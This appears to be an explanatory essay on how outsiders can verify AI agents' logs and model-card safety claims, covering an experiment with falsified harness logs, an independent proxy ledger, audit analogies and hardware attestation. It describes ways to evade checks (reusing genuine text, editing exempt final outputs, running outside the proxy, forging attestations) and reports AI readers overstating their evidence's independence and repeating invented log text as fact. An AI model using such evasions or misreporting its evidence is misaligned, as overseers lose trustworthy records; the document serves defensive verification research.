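The researchers began with the sixteen agent frameworks whose logs, according to their audit, an outsider cannot check without trusting the framework. A language model judged each framework's source code three times, citing the file and line for each verdict, and the majority verdict stood. A model from another company reached the same verdict on fifteen frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit. Two people re-judged 33 other verdicts from the wider audit and agreed with 26, just short of the 80 percent standard the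 researchers had set. No person re-judged the verdicts on whether outsiders could check the logs. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

The 28 false logs whose hash chains verified came from aider, a coding agent that the researchers made falsify its logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced.

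In the main experiment, five harnesses each ran fourteen short programming tasks twice with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software bugs. The researchers repeated the 140 runs with a DeepSeek model and ran 84 more with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

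The AI models Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each read the logs one at a time. Each log came with the error that the software gave before the run and the changes to the code at the end. For each log, the models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the software and judge whether someone had altered the log, quoting the passages they relied on. Human volunteers repeated parts of the exercise.

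To test the last question, the researchers took 115 logs and changed one item in a copy of each. Each change was an omission (such as a deleted message), a rewrite (such as a failed test reported as passed) or a fabrication. To keep the changes subtle, they revised their method until a strong Anthropic model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could identify the altered copy no more often than by guessing.

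| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered copy altered | Called a clean original altered | Overstated the share of its evidence that was corroborated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% | 55 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% | 46 points |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% | not reported |

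The logs were useful for finding faults. Given only the final code, no model named the fault in more than 17 percent of runs. The scores may be somewhat generous, because three AI models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, graded the answers, and people who re-graded a sample were stricter. But a reader can correctly diagnose a bug from a log without knowing whether the log is complete.

### Evidence that only looks independent

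The last column of the table measures whether a reader knows where its evidence comes from. Dai and colleagues used a fixed rule to identify who wrote each passage that a model quoted, and counted a passage as corroborated if it was anything other than the agent's own words. This standard was generous because it included tool output, which the harness had filed itself. Even so, only 69 percent of Claude's quotations, 41 percent of Gemini's and 48 percent of DeepSeek's were corroborated. The models' own figures were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher, respectively. Only 16 to 22 percent of the quotations came from material that the harness had not written, and 4 to 15 percent did not appear in the material at all.

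Five people who judged 100 of the quotations agreed with the fixed rule on 82. The rule's error is too small to explain the gaps of 46 and 55 points, but it matters more for Claude's gap of 18. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap there would be at least 10 points, and it was 30.

Suppose an AI model reads the example company's safety case and answers that "several independent sources" support the claim of human approval. Those sources could be the harness's log, a summary that the harness produced from the log, and the agent's own statement that it had asked for approval. The verifier should work out who wrote each item from how the system produces it, and should not rely on the model's impression that the sources are independent.

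### What a reader's suspicion is worth

Gemini caught the most altered logs, but it also flagged 42 percent of the clean ones as altered. Its flagging rate was 43 percentage points higher on altered copies than on clean originals, and Claude's was 44 points higher, so Gemini mainly flagged logs more readily and was no better than Claude at telling the two kinds apart.

False alarms matter a great deal when most records are honest. Suppose a verifier receives 1,000 logs and 100 of them contain an alteration. At the measured rates, Gemini would flag 85 altered logs and 378 clean ones, so fewer than one in five of its alarms would be right. Claude would flag 49 altered logs and 45 clean ones, so about half of its alarms would be right, but it would miss the other 51 altered logs. The human panel would flag 37 altered logs and 90 clean ones. A verifier could use any of them to choose which logs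 to investigate first, but none gives good grounds for accusing or clearing a producer.

The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the aider logs were faithful accounts of their runs, including 14 honest logs for comparison. Neither model could detect a missing reply. Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest logs (its answer for one more was unreadable). DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, and 11 of the 14 honest logs.

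Claude did much better with the added sentences and flagged all 14. DeepSeek flagged 11 of 14, but no more than it had flagged among the honest logs. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A verifier who uses an AI model to summarise logs may therefore pass on a falsehood that the same model would have caught if asked to look for it.

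These rates come from a narrow test of five harnesses, with tasks of at most seven minutes and careful changes to one item in each log. Clumsier forgeries should be easier to spot. The human readers were volunteers whom the researchers knew, not professional auditors. Claude may have had an advantage in reading logs of runs it had driven itself, and its score for naming the fault fell from 91 percent to 83 percent on the DeepSeek runs and 88 percent on the GPT-5.5 runs. Stronger readers may well notice more than these three models did.

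### Why a coherent false record defeats a good reader

Some false records are identical to true ones, so better readers will not solve the whole problem. Dai and colleagues found an unplanned example in SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts only one tool call in each reply. In one run the model sent three calls, the harness rejected the reply and asked for one, and the model then sent one. The harness saved the final call and its result, but not the first reply or its own rejection. SWE-agent saved incomplete logs in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers noticed only because their test system kept a separate log outside the harness.

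If the model had sent only one call from the start, the harness could have saved exactly the same log. A reader who sees only that log has to give the same answer in both situations, so it will either miss the omission or accuse an honest run. However intelligent the reader is, its rate of true alarms on such logs must equal its rate of false alarms.

A dishonest producer can aim for this result. Suppose the example company's model complied with 31 harmful requests, and the tester replaces 19 of the harmful replies with refusals before the test software calculates the totals. The software then reports 12 out of 1,000, the breakdown adds up and the dates are right. An honest tester with a safer model could have produced the same file.

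A verifier gains something by asking for the detailed files, because a full set of replies, times, settings and costs gives a careless liar more chances to make a mistake than a single percentage does. But the producer can avoid much of the difficulty of faking these files by running a genuine test on a more cautious model and presenting the results under the released model's name. The replies, times and costs would all be real and would fit together, and only the model's name would be false.

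## Getting a second record from outside the producer's control

If an honest run and a dishonest one can produce the same file, the verifier needs a record written by someone else. Daihatsu's investigators exposed many false reports by comparing them with the laboratory's records, but Daihatsu held both, and someone more thorough would have falsified both. This is much harder when a second producer keeps its own record of the same events outside the first producer's control.

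To find a second record, the verifier should identify the systems that the event had to pass through. A payment goes through a bank, and an email goes through the recipient's mail server. An AI agent has to call a model and then act on some computer. If someone other than the producer keeps records at one of these points, the verifier can compare them with the producer's account and ask the producer to explain any differences.

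### A ledger on both sides of the agent

Dai and colleagues built a second producer, which they call a second writer, for AI agents. The harnesses ran inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the researchers controlled, and the sandbox kept a ledger at two points.

The first recording point is between the harness and the model. All traffic between them goes through a proxy, a relay program that copies every request and reply into the ledger. The second is between the agent and the computer it works on, where the sandbox logs every program the agent starts and every file it changes. A hash chain and an outside timestamp seal the ledger, which the harness did not write. Another program copies the harness's own log as it is being written, so later edits to that log can also be detected.

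After the run, software splits the log and the ledger into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the details of one tool call, or the output of one tool. The software then looks for each log unit in the ledger and each ledger unit in the log.

Suppose an agent runs some tests, the tool outputs "2 failed", and the model replies "Two tests still fail". The harness leaves that reply out of its log and adds "All tests pass" at the end. The software checks the ledger against the log and finds that "Two tests still fail" is missing from the log, which is an omission. It also checks the log against the ledger and finds that the model never sent "All tests pass", which is a fabrication. If the harness also changed the tool's output to "0 failed" in the log, this second check would detect that too, because the harness had sent the model the original output.

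The software matches text and does not judge whether an entry looks suspicious. It needs a short rule for each log format, 15 to 26 lines of code, to split the file into units. It also needs a list of exemptions for entries that appear in an honest log but not in the model traffic. For example, an agent's last tool output often never goes back to the model because the run ends first. The researchers defined each exemption by the entry's position in the log, not its wording, which a liar could easily imitate.

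### How many alterations the comparison found

The comparison did well in all five tests below, but the conditions differed. The last column counts the unaltered logs that the reverse check wrongly reported.

| Test | Conditions | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| aider lies during the run | The researchers knew what was false | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs | The software could see the original of each altered log | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
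| DeepSeek runs | One unseen log at a time, in five formats | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 with all exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | The researchers had fixed every rule and exemption before the first run | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses | The same fixed rules, tested later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Of the 17 alterations missed on the Claude runs, 15 were in SWE-agent's logs, where the researchers used only the check for omissions. The 109 alterations found on the DeepSeek runs consisted of 38 of 43 fabrications, all 28 rewrites and 43 of 44 omissions. Most human and AI readers had missed at least half of the altered logs in their test.

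The researchers had named three types of exemption before reading the logs from the DeepSeek runs. With only those three, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs (32 percent). Most of these false alarms came from the last tool output, which the researchers had exempted for one log format but not yet for two others. After seeing the logs, they added further exemptions, and the number fell to 1. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because false alarms are easy to remove once their causes are known.

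In the earlier example of 1,000 logs, 100 of them altered, software given only the exemptions named beforehand would flag about 95 altered logs and 290 clean ones, so only about one flagged log in four would have been altered. A verifier who meets a new log format should expect a similar result at first, and should check whether the harness's normal behaviour explains the early alarms.

The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence, because the researchers committed the rules and exemptions to their code repository before any of those logs existed. None of the 84 clean logs set off the reverse check. With a sample this small, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 3.5 percent would still raise no alarms about one time in twenty, assuming the logs are independent. Lax rules do not explain the result, because the software flagged all 199 clean logs from the DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 runs when the researchers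 compared them with the ledger of a different task.

The 52 of 56 for the last two harnesses includes five omissions that the pre-written script missed because it could not properly read one harness's database export. The comparison found them after the researchers decoded the export.

The check for omissions also correctly flagged 15 of the 84 clean logs, all from SWE-agent. SWE-agent does not save the replies it rejects, so its logs of the GPT-5.5 runs were missing 37 of the 412 tool calls the model sent. Across 365 unaltered logs, the comparison found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent.

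### What a liar who knows the rules can do

The misses show which gaps a careful liar would exploit. Of the five fabrications missed on the DeepSeek runs, three repeated text already in the ledger, and two were in parts of the log that the rules do not cover. The one rewrite missed on the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output, which is exempt. A dishonest producer may well want to change an agent's final test result more than any other line.

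The researchers also gave a DeepSeek model the rules, the exemptions and the relevant ledger entries, and asked it to add one undetectable falsehood to each of 100 logs. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new wording. In the other 35 it reused a genuine sentence from the run, and all passed because the software checked only whether the model had ever sent that text. The equivalent in a log of approvals would be to copy a real approval of one payment and attach it to another.

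A stricter version of the rule counts each ledger entry as evidence for only one log entry. After a one-line correction, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the attacking model had been told about the change. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, while the original rule flagged none of them.

### A harness that tells the model the same lie

A ledger of model traffic records what the harness sent to the model, which may be false. Dai and colleagues tested this with code that changed failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the log. The harness then sent the false results to the model, the proxy copied them into the ledger, and the log and the ledger agreed.

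When a program ends, it leaves an exit code, a number that is zero by convention if the program succeeded. The sandbox had recorded a non-zero exit code for each failed test, which contradicted the "pass" in the log. The code had a failed result to falsify in 11 of the 14 runs, and the exit codes revealed the falsification in all 11. There were no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

Twelve of the 14 runs ended with the fault fixed anyway. In the other two the fault remained, and Claude, reading only the log, correctly judged both repairs unsuccessful. When the researchers also gave it the ledger, it judged both successful. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a verifier should compare records entry by entry, since a reader may become more confident after seeing the same lie twice.

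An exit code shows whether a program failed, but not what it printed. If a harness changed "12 harmful replies" to "3" in the output of a program that ran normally, the exit code would be zero either way. If that output was the last one and never went to the model, neither part of the ledger would contain the true number.

### Events that the ledger does not cover

The ledger covers only what passes its two recording points. If the harness can call a model by another route, or send work to another computer, those events appear in neither record. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers closed this gap by putting the harness on a network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. They did not test runs made entirely outside the sandbox. A company could run its agent 10,000 times with the proxy and 400 times without it, and every comparison for the 10,000 would still succeed.

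Overhead is a smaller obstacle. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger itself needed roughly as much storage as the logs. The researchers' software used 2.78 times as much storage as the logs, because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the software kept a copy of each version.

A bigger problem is that the design assumes the operator, the party running the sandbox, is honest. An ordinary program in the sandbox can add rows to the ledger but cannot change or delete them, but the operator owns the database and can remove that protection. If the company that sells the agent is also the operator, it can rewrite the log and the ledger to match. Comparing the two would then catch bugs in the harness and dishonest employees who lack access to the ledger, but not falsification by the company itself.

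The model's provider keeps its own copies of the calls, which can serve as a second record. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the first three GPT-5.5 harnesses, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. Both checks reached the same findings from the provider's copies on all 84 runs. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those matched too, but the other 158 calls had no outside record.

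This experiment covered one provider. The researchers were both operator and verifier, and they collected the copies within 24 hours of each call, so the test doesn't show how an outsider would obtain them. The provider also has no record of the programs and files on the operator's computer. A company that runs its own model on its own machines may have no outside provider. A provider that colludes with the company, perhaps to keep a large customer, can also supply false copies.

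### Who countersigns a metal certificate

Metal buyers faced the problem of who controls the second record long before AI companies did. A customer cannot judge the strength of an aluminium part by looking at it, so the manufacturer supplies a certificate. The European standard EN 10204 grades these certificates by the evidence behind them. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *EN 10204:2004*, a type 2.1 certificate is only a declaration that the goods match the order. A type 2.2 certificate adds test results, which may come from other goods made in the same way. Types 3.1 and 3.2 require test results from the ordered goods themselves, following the product's specification.

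The manufacturer's inspector signs both type 3.1 and type 3.2. This inspector must be independent of the manufacturing department but still works for the manufacturer. Type 3.2 also requires the signature of an inspector who represents the purchaser or whom official regulations designate.

LRQA's *Understanding EN 10204* (2023), a guide from a company that sells these inspections, describes the outside inspector's work. The inspector visits the factory, identifies the metal and checks that its markings trace back to the chemical analysis of the original melt. The inspector then checks that the test piece carries the same identity and watches the tests. If the results meet the specification, the inspector countersigns the certificate and stamps the metal. Marking the test piece makes it harder for the manufacturer to substitute a stronger one, because the mark would have to be forged. The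 guide has no figures on how often inspectors catch a false result. LRQA also offers to witness tests remotely, which saves travel but leaves the inspector more dependent on what the manufacturer shows.

Kobe Steel's false certificates illustrate the weakness of an internal signature. Deka and Sarkar compare them to type 3.1 certificates, because Kobe Steel alone had validated them. According to the company's *Report on investigation into the causes* (2017), staff who collected test results in its aluminium and copper business could falsify them, and the quality assurance or manufacturing department could alter results already in the computer system. Managers could ask for permission to change the data or grant it to themselves. At the plants where the misconduct occurred, the people who guaranteed quality worked in the same department as those who ran the inspections. Employees also moved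 between manufacturing and quality jobs, so some supervisors had once falsified results themselves.

A department can be independent on the organisation chart while its staff share managers, career paths and access to the data with the people they check. Kobe Steel (2018) reported that some staff had changed results that missed customers' specifications and others had invented results for products that nobody had measured. An inspector at the test could have noticed that nobody was taking a measurement, but a second signature from within the company added little.

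The company found the falsification in August 2017, when its aluminium and copper business compared test reports with the raw data, as Daihatsu later did. The comparison was possible because the original measurements still existed. During the wider internal inspection that followed, investigators met interference at one plant, and the company handed the inquiry to a committee of outside lawyers. By then it had counted 525 affected customers, and the committee's work added 163 more.

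An AI company's safety team that reports to the managers who want to release the model is in a similar position to Kobe Steel's quality department. Its signature on a test result gives some assurance, particularly when the team can refuse to sign without consequences, but it corresponds to type 3.1. A type 3.2 equivalent needs an outsider who checks which model is being tested and watches the test.

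### Why the verifier has to ask directly

Even a genuine second producer is of little use if the first producer relays its answer. Financial auditors therefore use external confirmation. To check whether a company really has 50 million euros in the bank, an auditor writes to the bank, and the bank replies to the auditor. Under ISA 505, the international auditing standard for such requests, the auditor keeps control of the process by deciding whom to ask, sending the request and arranging for the reply to come straight back. A bank statement that the company hands over is weaker evidence, because the company could have forged it.

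The German payments company Wirecard shows what can happen when an auditor doesn't get records directly from an outside source. Wirecard reported about 1.9 billion euros in accounts that trustees supposedly managed for it in Asia. In June 2020, the Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone three years without checking directly with a Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to hold up to a billion euros. According to the newspaper, EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee.

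Wirecard later claimed that the money was at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said that Wirecard was not a client and that documents in their names were false. Wirecard then conceded that the 1.9 billion euros probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later. EY called the case an elaborate fraud involving several parties.

One of the Philippine banks also suspended a junior employee whose signature appeared on a false document. So an answer from somebody at the right bank is not enough. A careful auditor finds the bank's contact details independently, writes to the office that normally answers such requests and is wary of any employee the company introduces.

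A verifier who wants a model provider's copies of an agent's calls should have the provider send them directly. If the company downloads the copies and forwards them, the verifier has only received another document from the company. The provider will normally need its customer's permission, so the verifier should ask the company for written consent before the provider deletes anything. The company can have good reasons to refuse, such as its own customers' privacy, in which case the verifier should offer to accept a narrower set of data. If the company rejects every version, its own log remains the only evidence, and the verifier should say so in the report.

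### Second producers for a model card

Different outsiders have evidence on different parts of a claim such as the example company's figure of 12 harmful replies in 1,000, but none has evidence on all of it.

An outside evaluator can send the 1,000 requests from its own computer and save the replies as they arrive. The company then cannot rewrite a reply or lower the count without contradicting the evaluator's copy. The evaluator still relies on the company to identify the model, because the company decides which model answers. If the evaluator only receives a file of replies after the test, it has no independent record to check the file against.

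If the company rents computers from a cloud host, the host's billing records could reveal test runs that the company left out. If the company ran the test 20 times and published only the best result, the records would show about 20 times as much computing as one test needs. This only works if the company uses a separate account for testing, since other work would otherwise hide the difference. The host would not know what the replies were, and a company with its own data centre has no host to ask.

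Customers keep records of what the released model did for them. These are useful evidence of the model's real operating conditions, which the company may have changed for the test. But customers rarely send a balanced set of harmful requests, so their records can more easily disprove a claim that the model never does something than confirm that it does so 1.2 percent of the time.

A second device can check a recorded result by repeating the calculation. In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) ran the same matrix multiplications, the basic arithmetic of AI models, on two graphics cards of the same type. The results were identical to the last bit in all 12 combinations of number format and matrix size. Flipping a single bit in one card's result raised the relative difference between the two from 0 to 0.159. Someone else with the inputs and a suitable card could detect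 a rewritten result in the same way.

Speed did not reproduce as well. In one number format, one card was consistently 2.56 percent faster than the other card of the same model. A verifier can therefore ask for exact agreement on a deterministic calculation but has to allow some variation in a speed claim. Two other operations, which add numbers into shared memory locations, gave slightly different results even when repeated on the same card.

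Alpay and Başaran then simulated collusion by giving four copies of a result the same error, half the size of the correct output. They chose the error to pass a mathematical check whose test values the producer knew in advance, so all four copies agreed and passed. Agreement between devices is good evidence against a random fault on one of them, but not against deliberate error when one party controls them all. When Alpay and Başaran instead calculated the test values from each claimed result, the producer could no longer choose an error that would pass, and the check caught it on all four copies. They ran all the devices themselves, so the experiment demonstrates the technique but not an independent witness. It also tested arithmetic, not whole replies from a language model.

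### A second record for the invented audit trail

The example company's audit trail records 10,000 agent runs and lists a human approval for every risky action. The verifier can begin with payments, because a bank executes them. Suppose the trail lists 1,200 payments, all with approvals. With the company's written consent, the verifier asks the bank's confirmations office for a list of every payment from the agent's account in the same period, and the bank sends a list of 1,230.

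The verifier matches the payments one by one, by reference number, amount and time, and finds 1,195 in both records. The other 35 payments on the bank's list are missing from the trail, and 5 payments in the trail are missing from the bank's list. The totals differ by only 30, although there are 40 discrepancies. If the company had left out 35 payments and invented 35 others, the totals would have agreed, so the verifier has to compare individual entries in both directions.

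The bank may have rejected the 5 extra payments, and an employee using the same account may have made some of the 35 missing ones. The verifier should check any such explanation from the company against the bank's information. But a single unapproved risky payment by the agent among the 35 would refute the company's claim.

Because the bank's list includes every amount, the verifier can also calculate how much money the agent moved in payments below the company's $10,000 threshold for a risky payment. If 1,100 of the 1,230 payments were for $9,900, the company's claim would cover at most 130 of them.

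The bank does not know whether a person inside the company approved a payment. To check that, the verifier needs records from a step outside the company that every approval depends on. If managers sign in through an outside login service, its records show who was signed in and when. If the trail lists 300 approvals by a manager on a day when the service has no login for that person, the company has to explain how the manager approved anything. A login does not prove that the manager read the requests, and a program could have used the manager's open session.

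For future runs, it would be better if the bank held each payment until the manager confirmed it with the bank directly. The bank would then have its own record tying each confirmation to a particular payment, so the harness could not reuse a genuine approval for a different one. The company would have to set this up before the runs, because the bank cannot create evidence of past approvals.

Whole runs may also be missing from the trail. If the agent uses another company's model, that provider can list the identifiers of all calls billed to the agent's account. The verifier looks for each identifier in the audit trail, and any missing ones indicate runs or parts of runs that the trail omits. The verifier can check emails in a similar way because the recipients' mail systems have copies, but this would require the recipients' cooperation and would probably cover only a sample.

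A second record is harder to get for files, because no bank, provider or recipient needs to take part when the agent deletes a file on the company's own server. The company can keep a ledger of such deletions outside the harness, but it would control both records. To get a more independent record without bringing in another organisation, the verifier would need the company's own hardware to produce evidence that the company cannot falsify.

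## Using hardware attestation and mathematical proofs

Some processors can sign a statement about the program they are running, using a key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. If the example company ran its agent on such a processor, its server could produce evidence about deleted files without the company writing that evidence. The same hardware can provide evidence for the score in a model card. Mathematical proofs can provide similar evidence without special hardware, but they take far more computation.

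### How remote attestation works

The program runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of the processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key and certifies the matching public key.

Suppose the company wants to convince a distant verifier that its model complied with 12 of 1,000 harmful requests. Engineers call the procedure remote attestation, because the verifier never touches the machine:

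1. The author of the test program publishes its source code and build instructions. Anyone can build the program and calculate its hash.
2. The company starts the program in the enclave. The chip hashes what it loads, and this hash is the measurement.
3. The program loads the model, the test code and the 1,000 requests, and hashes each of them.
4. The program runs the test and counts the harmful replies.
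5. The program passes the chip the three hashes, the result and a random number that the verifier chose beforehand. The chip adds the measurement and signs everything together.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the published build. The random number shows that the attestation is not an old one. The three hashes show which model, test code and requests produced the result.

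The tester who logged 19 harmful replies as 2 could not do that here, because the program counts the replies and the chip signs the count. The tester could install another program that reports 2, but its measurement would not match that of the published build.

Someone still has to read the published program. If the company published a program that reports 12 whatever the model does, the chip would sign that result and the measurement would match. The program could also contain an honest mistake, such as a grader that counts partial answers as refusals.

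### From small classifiers to language models

Laminator (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) was the first system to build model cards from hardware attestations. It uses separate enclaves to describe the training data, train the model, measure its accuracy and fairness, and answer queries. Each enclave signs its own fragment of the card. The verifier's software checks each fragment against a list of what that enclave may attest to, so an enclave approved to describe training data cannot add an accuracy score. The software then assembles the card from the fragments that pass.

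The researchers tested Laminator on an ordinary processor with six small classifiers, which sorted census records, photographs of faces and film reviews. The largest had about 15 million parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The verifier has to trust the chip maker and whoever certifies the test data, because a hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether the data is any good.

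A company may refuse to show an auditor its model, and the auditor may not want the company to see the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run the audit while keeping both private. Both sides check the enclave's attestation, then encrypt their material so that only the enclave can open it. The enclave runs the auditor's code on the model, releases a single overall result and publishes the attestation in a transparency log.

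The same design covers the model after deployment. A new enclave loads the model only if its hash matches that of the audited model, and every reply comes with an attestation that ties it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful reply can show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to training language models on GPUs, the graphics processors that do most AI work. Training data are often too large for the enclave's protected memory, so the program reads records in random order from an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change them between readings. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as it arrives and combines the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order.

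In a simplified example, three records have the hashes 12, 35 and 8, and the program multiplies them and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The product is 3,360 and the remainder is 27, regardless of the order in which the hashes are multiplied. If someone changes the middle record and its hash becomes 36, the remainder becomes 22. PAL\*M also hashes each record's position along with its content, so the owner cannot swap one record for another unnoticed.

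| System | Training | Evaluation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | The make-up of the training data, and that a model came from particular data and settings | Accuracy, fairness and robustness | That an answer came from a particular model |
| Attestable Audits | Only that a compressed model came from a particular full one | Scores on the auditor's tests | That an answer came from the audited model |
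| PAL\*M | Data preparation, training, fine-tuning and compression | Test scores | Single answers and whole chat sessions |

A verifier can link these attestations by comparing model hashes. If the hash of the fine-tuned model matches the hash of the tested model, the two attestations concern the same model. If the customer's attestation also carries that hash, the company did not substitute a more cautious version for the test.

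### What attestation costs

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's servers with Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The enclave could use only ordinary processors and limited memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared the results with those of a 16-bit version on a GPU. One test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Speed is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

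| | Enclave, 4-bit | Ordinary processor without enclave, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

At these prices the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ratio between the ordinary processor without the enclave ($2.61) and the GPU ($0.12).

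The enclave probably did not lower the score. With 500 questions the margin of error is more than 4 points, and the compressed model scored 52.6 and 48.6 percent in two set-ups without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model could take in. The gap matters to a verifier because their design allows a company to have the compressed model audited and deploy the full one, and an attestation can prove that one came from the other but not that they behave alike.

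If the example company's 1,000 requests and replies came to 200,000 tokens, the test would take about 30 hours and cost about $12 in the enclave, compared with 17 minutes and 24 cents on the GPU. That price would deter almost no one. The main obstacle was that large models did not fit in the enclave.

Newer hardware has removed much of that obstacle. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost about 5 times as much as normal, but later measurements found much lower overheads. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that one protected Nvidia H100 processed 11.5 to 20.2 percent less work under load than the same GPU without protection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of only 1 to 3 percent on the newer B200 with carefully configured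 software, and 30 to 40 percent with standard settings. Their company, Confidential.ai, works in this field and has an interest in low figures.

Hashing and signing add further time. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests on an H100, a full MMLU run with Llama-3.1-8B took 7.93 minutes, including about 12 seconds for the attestation. The extra work took up 11 percent of the time when the program read the questions from disk, and less than 6 percent when it trained a small language model. Attesting a single short answer took 46 to 66 percent of the total time, because the program had to hash the whole model first. Over a chat session of 50 prompts, the share fell to between 4 and 11 percent.

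These systems were still small in scale. Chantasantitam and colleagues used one GPU and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and left training across many machines for future work.

### An attested audit trail

Attestation could also strengthen the example company's log of 10,000 agent runs, which the harness writes. If the company published the harness's code and ran it in an enclave, the verifier could read the code and check that it logs every file deletion and never writes an approval by itself.

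An attested harness can log only what passes through its enclave, so it won't record an employee deleting a file with another program. It also can't show whether a manager read a request before approving it. Similarly, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that trusted hardware can show a program fetched a weather report from a particular site, but not that the report is right. An attested harness can show that an approval came from a manager's account, but the verifier needs the login service's records to learn who was using it.

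Developers can use the same method to show that a safety filter was on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system for cases where agent developers might falsely advertise their safeguards. The agent and an open-source filter run together in an enclave, and each response carries an attestation that the filter's code ran first. A customer of the example company could use the attestation to check that the product runs the same filter as the test did. It would not show that the filter is effective.

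### When the producer owns the machine

Attestation is most useful against a dishonest producer who cannot interfere with the hardware. But the example company may own the server, keep it in its own building and employ the engineers who maintain it.

In 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that people with physical access to the machines and equipment costing less than $1,000 could forge attestations that passed as genuine. *Poster*, a short summary of that work by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside what their products protect against. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from PAL\*M's guarantees. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before the disclosure, had relied on isolation and encrypted memory to keep out an attacker with physical access.

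Even an attestation from a machine in the company's own building is stronger evidence than the company's signature, because forging it takes skill and deliberate effort that typing a false number does not. But it is not independent evidence, and the verifier should not count it as a record from a second producer.

A third party can host the machine so that the model's owner cannot physically tamper with it. The prototype of Attestable Audits, for example, ran on Amazon's servers. The verifier then has to trust Amazon, which both designed the protected hardware and maintains it. A company may hesitate to send its model to another firm's data centre, but the enclave encrypts the model there, and a large cloud host has less reason to steal its customer's secrets than a dishonest producer has to forge its own test result.

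The verifier also needs to know that the attestation came from that data centre and not from a similar machine elsewhere. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine should sign a certificate containing the chip's unique identifier. The verifier first checks the attestation as usual, then checks that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. The organisation can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine or suspects tampering.

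Sakurai compares TEE Anchor with the chip makers' own schemes. TEE Anchor covers several makers' chips, and any organisation can use it. AMD's and Intel's schemes each work only on the company's own chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud providers. Other researchers rely on an additional security chip, which takes hundreds of milliseconds to use and could itself have flaws.

That openness is a problem for the verifier because the example company could endorse its own servers, producing a valid certificate that adds no assurance. Sakurai also excludes cases where the endorsing organisation looks after its machines badly or lets an attacker in. The endorsement is therefore only as trustworthy as the organisation behind it, much like the outside inspector's signature on a metal certificate.

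Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each verifier can choose which attestation to trust. If a verifier requires all of the attestations, a forger must defeat every one. However, one broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the test.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The assurance comes from mathematics, so it doesn't depend on who owns the machine.

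To prove a test result, the company first publishes a commitment to its model. Like a hash, the commitment prevents the company from swapping the model later, and it also hides the model completely. Software then expresses the model's calculation as a long list of equations that hold only if every step is right. The company proves it knows numbers that satisfy all the equations and match the commitment. The auditor's software checks the proof, which usually takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

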